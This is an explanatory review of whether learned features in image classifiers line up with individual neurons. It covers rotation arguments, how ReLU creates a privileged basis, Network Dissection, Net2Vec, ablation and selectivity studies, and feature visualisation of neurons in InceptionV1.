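# Do learned features align with individual neurons? Evidence from vision networks and competing explanations

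## What it means for a feature to line up with a neuron

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image's pixels and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. It computes the scores using layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, until the scores come out right. Nobody chooses what each neuron should respond to. Some neurons, which researchers call monosemantic, respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Polysemantic neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats.

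Researchers have argued since 2013 over why the same trained network contains some neurons that line up with single features and others that don't. The answer matters for interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, because explaining a network neuron by neuron works only to the extent that neurons match features.

Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on the ImageNet classification task, which is to choose the correct label for a photograph from 1,000 options. Some labels are very similar. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog, which belong to separate classes. Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet contest with AlexNet, which has only 8 layers. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) attributes AlexNet's failure to match human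 accuracy to this depth. Szegedy and colleagues won in 2014 with the 22-layer InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. ResNet-50 is a later network with 50 layers and shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output.

### Neurons, features and directions

In a layer with two neurons, each neuron outputs one number for a given picture. The pair of numbers, say (1, 0), is the layer's activation vector. It is a point in a plane, with neuron 1's output on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis. These are the layer's native axes. A real layer works the same way with hundreds of axes.

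All three image networks above are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights across the picture, and each set computes the same thing at every position. The outputs of one set over all positions make up a channel, and the whole channel counts as one neuron. The first of InceptionV1's repeated building blocks, for example, outputs 256 channels on a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so each of the 784 positions has its own activation vector of 256 numbers. A channel that detects curves in this output is a single neuron applied 784 times.

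"Feature" is harder to define. Loosely, it is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a car wheel. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more precise definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and are not fully satisfied with any of them. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people can understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. The definition they prefer is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it is awkward for the question of alignment because it makes features line up with neurons in large enough networks by definition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*,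 avoid this problem by defining features as the units of a network's representation that do not break down further into simpler independent factors. This definition leaves open where in the layer a feature sits, though it is not obvious how to check that a unit cannot be broken down further.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. In the two-neuron layer, the direction (1, 0) is neuron 1 alone, and (0.71, 0.71) is an equal mixture of both. Many researchers work on the assumption that networks represent features as directions: each feature $f_i$ has a direction $W_i$, and a picture that contains several features at strengths $x_i$ produces the sum

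$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Only the last step, from features to activation vector, has to be linear. The computation that detects fur from the pixels can be arbitrarily complicated. In the strictest sense of alignment, every $W_i$ has a single non-zero entry. Elhage and colleagues call such a representation basis-aligned, and they call a representation partially basis-aligned if every $W_i$ has only a few non-zero entries.

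### Why the axes of a linear layer mean nothing

A rotation changes the axes while keeping every length and every angle between activation vectors. For two neurons, a rotation by 45 degrees is the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix},$$

where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt{2}$.

Suppose neuron 1 measures curves, neuron 2 measures fur, and the layer is linear, meaning it only multiplies its input by weights. A unit in the next layer picks out curves with the weights (1, 0). A picture with a curve and no fur gives the activation vector (1, 0), so the unit outputs 1.

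Now rotate the layer. The same picture gives (0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 has become a measure of curves minus fur and neuron 2 a measure of curves plus fur, so anyone inspecting them would call both neurons mixed. But change the weights of the unit downstream from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and it puts out 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, exactly as before. The same correction works for every picture and every unit. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write the general case for two linear layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and any rotation $O$:

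$$W_2\,O^{-1}\,O\,W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The two versions of the network compute the same function, even though neurons seem to respond to single features in one and to mixtures of features in the other. The features still exist as directions, and one can still look for them, but there is no reason to expect those directions to line up with individual neurons.

This also applies to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that every layer reads from and writes to this stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. They also noted that ResNets differ because they have activation functions on their residual path. In *Privileged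 Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the stream of a trained language model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation and barely changed, while retraining from a different random start changed it by much more.

### What ReLU changes

Most layers in an image network multiply their inputs by weights and then apply a nonlinear activation function. InceptionV1 uses ReLU throughout. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, setting negative values to zero and leaving other values unchanged.

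Let the values before ReLU be z = (1, −1), and use the same 45-degree rotation R.

- ReLU first, then R: ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and R turns that into (0.71, 0.71).
- R first, then ReLU: R turns (1, −1) into (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it there.

The order of rotation and ReLU matters, so rotating before and un-rotating after, which worked for the linear layer, no longer works. For a second input, z = (0, −2), the original layer outputs (0, 0), which the next layer can distinguish from the (1, 0) it receives for the first input. In the rotated layer, R turns (0, −2) into (1.41, −1.41), and ReLU cuts that to (1.41, 0), which is also the output for the first input. Because the two inputs now produce the same output, no later layer, linear or nonlinear, can separate them and correct for the rotation.

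Some changes of axes do survive. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which ones for a range of activation functions. They looked for the invertible matrices A that have a partner B with

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

where σ is the activation function. With no activation function every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU the only survivors are matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, reordering is all that is left. They also proved that one can recover the axes from ReLU's survivors alone: any finite set of rays that all these matrices map onto itself must lie along the neuron axes. No data or training enters into it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas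 of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, rely on a closely related fact when they prove that the activation function decides whether a rescaling of a layer's values folds into the weights before it.

The algebra covers all possible inputs, but a network processes only real pictures, for which an imperfect correction might be enough. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied a matrix to the channels of one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random matrices whose effect can be exactly undone after ReLU. Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version, rotating and freezing one layer after another in a network that had reached 92% accuracy.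 Retraining could not invert the rotations, and the network performed about as badly as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

The rotated layer must be frozen in these experiments because further training could change its weights to cancel the rotation. The result therefore concerns a layer whose weights were already fitted to one set of axes during training, and it does not show what any single neuron in that layer represents.

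One might conclude that non-linearity is what makes axes special, but that is not quite right. Take a function that squashes the length of the activation vector and keeps its direction, such as

$$f(z) = \tanh(\lVert z \rVert)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

An isotropic activation function is non-linear, and rotating the activations before or after applying it gives the same result. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops a family of these functions. ReLU treats the axes differently from other directions because it acts on each axis separately.

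### The privileged basis

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The standard example is the native axes of a layer followed by ReLU. Definitions differ on whether to include an expected effect on features. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) uses the term for directions that the form of a function singles out, whether or not features line up with them. The second usage is safer because it separates the cause from the effect that people want to explain.

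Training can favour particular coordinates even when the architecture does not. In the language model whose residual stream could be rotated without changing its output, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found unusually large values concentrated in individual coordinates, typically 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a layer. Nothing in the architecture favoured those coordinates, so something in the training process must have.

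Whether neuron 1 stands for curves is a meaningful question in a layer with ReLU, though not in a linear layer. But features in a ReLU layer still need not line up with neurons. The layer can represent curves in the direction (0.71, 0.71), for example. Elhage and colleagues expect a privileged basis to encourage alignment, but they say it does not guarantee alignment and is only the minimal condition for asking the question.

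### Three claims that share the word "alignment"

People who write that features align with neurons may be claiming any of three things, and they measure them differently.

The first claim is that **a neuron responds to one recognisable thing**. Researchers usually check this by collecting the pictures that excite the neuron most and looking for a common subject. The claim is close to the strict definition above, but not the same. For example, a layer of three neurons could represent curves with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) and fur with (0, 0, 1). Each neuron would then respond to one thing, but the curve feature would be split between the first two neurons.

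The second is that **the same axis recurs in independently trained networks**. If a network is trained twice from different random starting weights, a neuron in one run should have a counterpart in the other that matches it up to reordering and rescaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that reordering a layer's neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. With ReLU, so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) uses *convergent basis hypothesis* for the idea that axes recur, and *arbitrary basis hypothesis* for the idea that two networks arrive at similar spaces with arbitrarily rotated axes.

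Brown and colleagues give evidence that a privileged basis does not guarantee that the same neurons will recur in separate training runs. They ran the rotation test on a small convolutional network and also compared neurons across separate runs of a different network, ResNet20, at several widths. The neurons did not match well between runs, even in the widest versions. From both results, they conclude that the choice of axes matters but no particular choice is required. By contrast, *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes separate runs as often learning essentially the same features and differing mainly in the order of the neurons.

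The third claim is that **activation vectors cluster near the axes**. It concerns the vectors produced by a whole set of pictures, and testing it doesn't require anyone to judge what the pictures have in common. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) rotates a cone through the plane containing two privileged axes and measures the fraction of all activation vectors that fall inside it at each angle. In a typical run, the cone extended about 26 degrees to each side of its center. If the fraction rises each time the cone passes an axis, the vectors are clustering there.

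Two networks, A and B, show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. The networks come from separate training runs and have two neurons each. Each neuron in the table responds with strength 1 when the picture contains one of its subjects and with 0 otherwise.

| Neurons of A | Neurons of B | Typical picture | One thing per neuron | Same axes in A and B | Vectors near the axes |
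|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curves; fur | curves; fur | both subjects at once | yes | yes | no |
| curves; fur | wheels; grass | one subject at a time | yes | no | yes |
| cats and cars; dogs and trees | cats and cars; dogs and trees | one subject at a time | no | yes | yes |
| cats and cars; dogs and trees | cats and trees; dogs and cars | one subject at a time | no | no | yes |

In the third and fourth rows, every activation vector lies exactly on an axis, yet every neuron is mixed. Clustering over a whole dataset therefore can't establish that neurons stand for concepts, though it does suggest it. Bird grants this and adds that a proper test would have to split the pictures by subject and check whether each subject has its own neuron.

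Bird also argues that neurons probably do not correspond to concepts when vectors do not cluster near the axes. The first row is a counterexample. Both of its neurons are perfectly clean, but nearly every picture contains both a curve and fur, so the activation vectors sit around (1, 1), as far from both axes as they can get. In a real network, the inference is reasonable if most features are absent from most pictures, but it is shakier for features that regularly occur together, such as a dog's fur and snout.

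## Single neurons against random directions, 2013 to 2018

By the early 2010s, researchers were interpreting neurons by looking at the images that activated them most. This practice rests on the assumption that individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by applying the same method to random directions.

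If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector for the picture $x$, the value of neuron $i$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ with $e_i$, a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The usual method therefore looks for pictures that come close to

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

where $I$ is a set of pictures that the network did not see in training. To examine a random direction, Szegedy and colleagues put a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$.

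On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The images that most activated a random direction shared features just as clearly, such as a loop at the lower left. The same was true of photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is no distinction between single neurons in the high layers and random combinations of them, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

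The evidence was thin for such a broad conclusion. The MNIST figures show four neurons and four random directions, with about ten digits for each, and the reader has to judge the rows by eye. The paper gives no score and doesn't count the directions whose pictures had nothing in common. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the method covers only a particular subset of inputs and does not explain how the layer behaves on the rest.

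### Object detectors in a scene classifier

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported neurons whose responses seemed too specific to be accidental. They trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on Places, a dataset of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as office, restaurant and street. The labels named only the scene, not the objects in it.

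To find out what each neuron responded to, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw the 60 pictures that most strongly activated a neuron, cropped to the regions responsible. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit, and placed the theme on a six-level scale from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their pictures.

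In the last convolutional layer, 15 of the 256 neurons detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding to a particular type of lamp. Objects tended to have more neurons if they appeared more often in a separate set of labelled scenes (correlation 0.54) or were the most informative object for identifying more scene categories (correlation 0.84). But 115 of the 256 neurons did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these neurons might result from incomplete learning, or might represent textures and parts.

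The 2014 study showed that many neurons have a recognisable theme, which Szegedy and colleagues had also found. It did not examine random directions, so it conflicts with the 2013 paper less than Bird implies by citing the two as opposite answers to the question of alignment. Settling whether neurons are better than random directions required scoring both on the same scale.

### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

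Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a set of labelled pictures. Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Label the pictures.** The team merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts of six kinds: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, though scene and texture labels cover whole pictures. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".
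2. **Threshold the neuron.** For neuron $k$, they record its activation at every position in every picture and choose the threshold $T_k$ that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and keep the pixels above $T_k$. These pixels form the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$.
3. **Measure the overlap.** If $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region for concept $c$, the score is the number of pixels in both the mask and the region, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts added up over the dataset:

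$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

4. **Apply a cut-off and count.** A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score, called intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, only the highest-scoring one counts. The result for a layer is its number of distinct concepts, so six lamp neurons would add one to the total.

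In a toy dataset of ten pictures with 1,000 pixels each, the neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the 10,000 pixels, which is 50. Dogs cover 300 pixels, 35 of which are also in the mask. The union is 50 + 300 − 35 = 315 pixels, so the score is 35/315, or about 0.11, and the neuron counts as a dog detector.

The threshold keeps all the scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. Even if all 50 mask pixels had fallen on dogs, the score would have been only 50/300, or about 0.17. Bau and colleagues add that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

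They also had human raters check the labels, using only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic method is therefore much more reliable for the objects and parts in late layers than for the simple patterns in early ones.

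### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues then compared two hypotheses. If recognisable concepts appear in most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had argued, rotating a layer should change which concepts have detectors but leave the number of such concepts about the same. If training instead aligns individual neurons with concepts, rotation should reduce that number.

*Network Dissection* (2017) took the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places and multiplied their activation vectors by a random rotation $Q$. Each coordinate of the rotated layer mixes all 256 neurons, with weights typically about 1/16 in size because their squares must add up to 1. The paper scored these mixtures as if they were neurons and found 80% fewer distinct detectors than in the original layer.

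They also rotated the axes partway, using the fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of turns in up to 128 planes, each by its own angle, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies every angle by $\alpha$. If $Q$ turns a plane by 90 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns it by 45. The number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

Rotating the layer need not change classification accuracy, because the rest of the network can start by undoing the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn from the rotated layer. They froze AlexNet up to the pooled output of the fifth layer and retrained the three layers above from scratch. Accuracy, originally 50.3%, reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

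Here the rotation comes after ReLU, so the weights that come next can absorb any rotation. Many features lay along neurons even though the layers above did not require it. This is consistent with the experiments of Godfrey and colleagues and of Brown and colleagues, in which rotating a frozen layer's values before ReLU reduced the network's accuracy and retraining could not fully restore it.

The extended study also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on a 365-category version of Places and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost many detectors. The Places network started with more detectors and lost more of them.

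However, a random direction is a weak baseline. Suppose every feature were an equal mixture of three neurons, with a weight of 0.58 on each. No feature would line up with a single neuron, but each of its three neurons would still track it far better than a random mixture of all 256 would. The rotation experiment therefore shows that features in these networks lie closer to the neuron axes than chance would put them, but not that they lie on the axes.

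### Why both results can stand

Szegedy and colleagues looked at the strongest responses, while Bau and colleagues scored responses over a whole dataset. A direction can seem to represent a single concept when judged by its strongest responses, even if scoring it over the whole dataset shows that it responds to several.

A layer might have two neurons, one that responds only to curves and one that responds only to fur, and a dataset in which no picture contains both. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes the two. Three pictures with curves at strengths 10, 9 and 8 score 8, 7.2 and 6.4 in this direction, while the strongest fur picture, at strength 10, scores 6 and ranks fourth. Anyone who looks at only the top three pictures will see curves and no fur, and will conclude that the direction represents curves.

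The overlap score detects such mixtures because it counts every pixel above the threshold. In the toy dataset, a random direction might also have 50 pixels above its threshold, with only the strongest ten on dogs. The pictures that activate it most would show dogs, but its score would be 10/340, or about 0.03, which is too low to count.

In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top pictures for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction was less consistent over the whole dataset when measured by the overlap score. Szegedy and colleagues' observation was therefore probably correct, but their conclusion that neurons are no different from random directions did not follow from it. The rotation experiment is good evidence against that conclusion.

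The newer method also has limitations, most of them due to its fixed list of concepts. A neuron that responds cleanly to something missing from Broden gets a low score, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. None of the six kinds of concept covers shapes such as curves, which is a serious gap for early layers. Even when the list includes a suitable concept, the assigned label may differ from the one a person would choose. One neuron that people described as a window detector was labelled "chequered". In principle, random directions could also respond to coherent properties that have no name in English, and the score would not capture those either.

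A more serious weakness for mixed neurons is that only the top label counts, so a neuron that responds to two things can pass as a detector for one of them. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The number of detectors in a layer therefore doesn't measure how many of its neurons are monosemantic. Other researchers were already documenting polysemantic neurons in the same architecture. Black and colleagues cite such neurons as one of the main reasons to analyze directions rather than single neurons.

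### Whether combinations do better than single neurons

If single neurons beat random mixtures, well-chosen mixtures might still beat single neurons. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this on AlexNet, mainly the version trained on ImageNet, with the pictures and labels from Broden. For each concept they learned a weight $w_k$ for every neuron in a layer and predicted which parts of a picture show the concept:

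$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big).$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of neuron $k$, and the bracketed term is 1 wherever the neuron exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a position counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half. Using a single neuron means setting all weights but one to zero. Fong and Vedaldi used training pictures to pick the best single neuron for each concept, then compared it with the learned combination on separate pictures.

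| Layer of AlexNet | Outlining the concept | Deciding whether the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The percentages give the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects, which made the weights hard to learn. In the fifth layer, average performance at outlining concepts peaked with only some of the neurons: eight for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses a 16-neuron version of Net2Vec as a baseline, alongside the full version and Network Dissection.

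Fong and Vedaldi also found that a single neuron's top pictures are a poor guide to how it responds to other pictures. For many pictures of dogs, the best dog neuron did not exceed its threshold anywhere, so its overlap with the dog was zero. When they sampled pictures from every tenth of the ranking, the combinations of neurons for dogs and aeroplanes gave sensible outlines for most pictures, even near the bottom, while the best single neurons did so only towards the top.

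This result could also arise if each feature had its own neuron, because "dog" is a category that people chose. A network might have one neuron for snouts, another for floppy ears and another for fur, and the best outline of a dog would then combine all three. The six lamp neurons of 2014 are consistent with this explanation, since each one would miss the other types of lamp. The comparison also favors combinations. A single neuron is a special case of a combination, so with enough data the combination should almost never do worse.

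For about 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, neurons that overlapped more with the concept on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. This result fits both readings, because the neurons combined for "dog" could each cleanly detect a part of a dog, or they could each carry part of a single feature that the network has split up.

Fong and Vedaldi also asked whether one neuron helps detect several concepts. One neuron in the fifth layer appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it helps to pick out sheep, horses and cows. In the outlining task, about 15% of the neurons in the first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. This figure reflects the length of the concept list more than the network. Some sharing was inevitable because the test divided 682 concepts among the layer's 64 neurons, an average of 10.7 each.

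They did argue more generally from such numbers that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene, so it must represent at least some concepts with combinations of neurons. The superposition account later started from the same shortage of neurons. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues had already tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, and many more distinct detectors appeared at similar accuracy. Going up to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons did not add a significant number of new detectors. Bau and colleagues could not tell whether AlexNet had reached its limit for separating concepts or no further concepts were useful for the task.

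### Whether the network depends on selective neurons

A neuron can respond to one recognisable thing and still contribute little to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became. They also gave each neuron a class selectivity index,

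$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues found little evidence that removing more selective neurons does more damage to a network. In a small network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that methods for finding the images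 that most activate single neurons might be misleading.

However, the index measures selectivity for classes, and they said they had not examined selectivity for features. Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (cats, dogs, deer and horses) are furry animals. A clean fur neuron that outputs 1 for these four and 0 for the rest has an index of 0.5. A mixed neuron that outputs 1 for cats and trucks and 0 for the rest has an index of 0.8. So the index does not show whether a neuron is clean or mixed.

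Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a neuron. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A neuron's class selectivity was a good predictor of the damage to its worst-hit class, though a poor predictor of the overall damage.

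They then repeated the measurement with random directions. They rotated the layer, set one coordinate of the rotated layer to zero, and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a neuron reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. This experiment complements the rotation experiment in Network Dissection because it needs no list of visual concepts and no human judge. It shows that neuron axes differ from random directions in their effect on the network's output, at least when measured by accuracy on single classes. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

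Later work supported the idea that each class relies on a small group of neurons. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, again trained on scenes. They measured how accurately the network could tell each class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, accuracy was 81.4%. It fell to 64.0% when they removed the four most important of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and to 53.5% when they removed the top 20. When they kept only those 20, accuracy was still 77.7%. The pattern held on average over all 365 classes.

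Bau and colleagues reported that the neurons that best matched a visual concept were the ones important for many classes. This makes sense if those neurons represent things that classes share, such as snow and trees, and it helps explain why an index based on single classes undervalues them.

Ablation can reveal only how a finished network uses its neurons. It cannot reveal whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. And if several neurons do the same job, removing one of them may change little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

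$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index over the network's neurons. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and under the strongest reward the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

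These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks develop class-selective neurons because such neurons are necessary. However, the penalty applied only to individual neurons, so a network might have kept its selective directions by rotating them away from the neuron axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which measures similarity while ignoring rotations and other invertible linear changes. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so a rotation could not account for the whole difference.

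The measure also ignores constant shifts, which can change the index without changing how well a neuron separates two groups. A neuron that outputs 11 for furry animals and 10 for everything else has an index of only about 0.03, but it separates the two groups as well as one that outputs 1 and 0.

As a second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations of neurons. This upper limit on selectivity fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the networks had lost selectivity in every direction. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the limit stayed almost the same at every penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty had less effect there because those layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes. But the limit would also have stayed stable if those layers had kept their class-selective directions and moved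 them off the neuron axes.

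## Clean and mixed neurons in InceptionV1, 2016 to 2021

Detector counts and ablation scores summarise hundreds of neurons at a time, so they reveal little about any one of them. Between 2016 and 2021, other researchers studied individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. Some neurons responded to one thing in every test, while others responded to subjects as different as cats and cars. Later explanations of imperfect alignment had to account for both kinds of neuron.

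The blocks of InceptionV1 are labeled from 3a, near the input, to 5b, near the output. Researchers write 4e:55 for neuron 55 in block 4e.

### Two ways to see what excites a neuron

The simpler way is the one Szegedy and colleagues had used, which is to look at the photographs that excite the neuron most, its "dataset examples". Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the target as

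$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \big(\Phi_{l,j}(x) - R_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $\Phi_{l,j}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ for the picture $x$, and $R_\theta(x)$ is a penalty on pictures that look unnatural.

Without such a constraint, the result is mostly fine-grained, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suppressed these patterns partly by shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture slightly at each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these small changes can build up.

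Both methods can mislead. Dataset examples show what tends to be present when a neuron is active, which may not be what activates it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) note in *Curve Detectors* that many of the photographs that most activate the curve neuron 3b:379 show clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector. Feature visualisation gives better evidence of cause, because the optimisation adds things to the picture to raise the activation. But it normally produces one extreme example, which may show only part of what the neuron responds to.

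The optimised picture for neuron 4a:143 seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several pictures together, with an extra term in the objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur. However, the extra term can add irrelevant details to the pictures.

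### Neurons with several facets

A neuron can respond to very different pictures and still represent one concept. For example, a neuron for the class "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted. Optimising an image to activate a neuron tends to mix its facets together when the optimisation starts from noise, so they separated the facets first, using a close relative of AlexNet. For each hidden neuron, they took the 1,000 pictures out of 50,000 that activated it most and clustered them by the similarity of their activation vectors. They then averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimisation from that average.

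Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed increasingly, first in rotation and colour and later in the number and kind of objects. In the two layers just before the output layer, many neurons looked like mixtures of very different concepts. One seemed to combine a scuba diver with a turtle, and the 15 pictures that activated it most also included whales and sharks.

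Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might describe this neuron best. They left open whether it was a true amalgam or whether their clusters had failed to separate its facets, and two other visualisation methods did not resolve the question. They also had to choose the number of clusters by hand, so the method can't determine how many facets a neuron has. It sometimes lost facets too. For example, optimisations that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended in a yellow dog.

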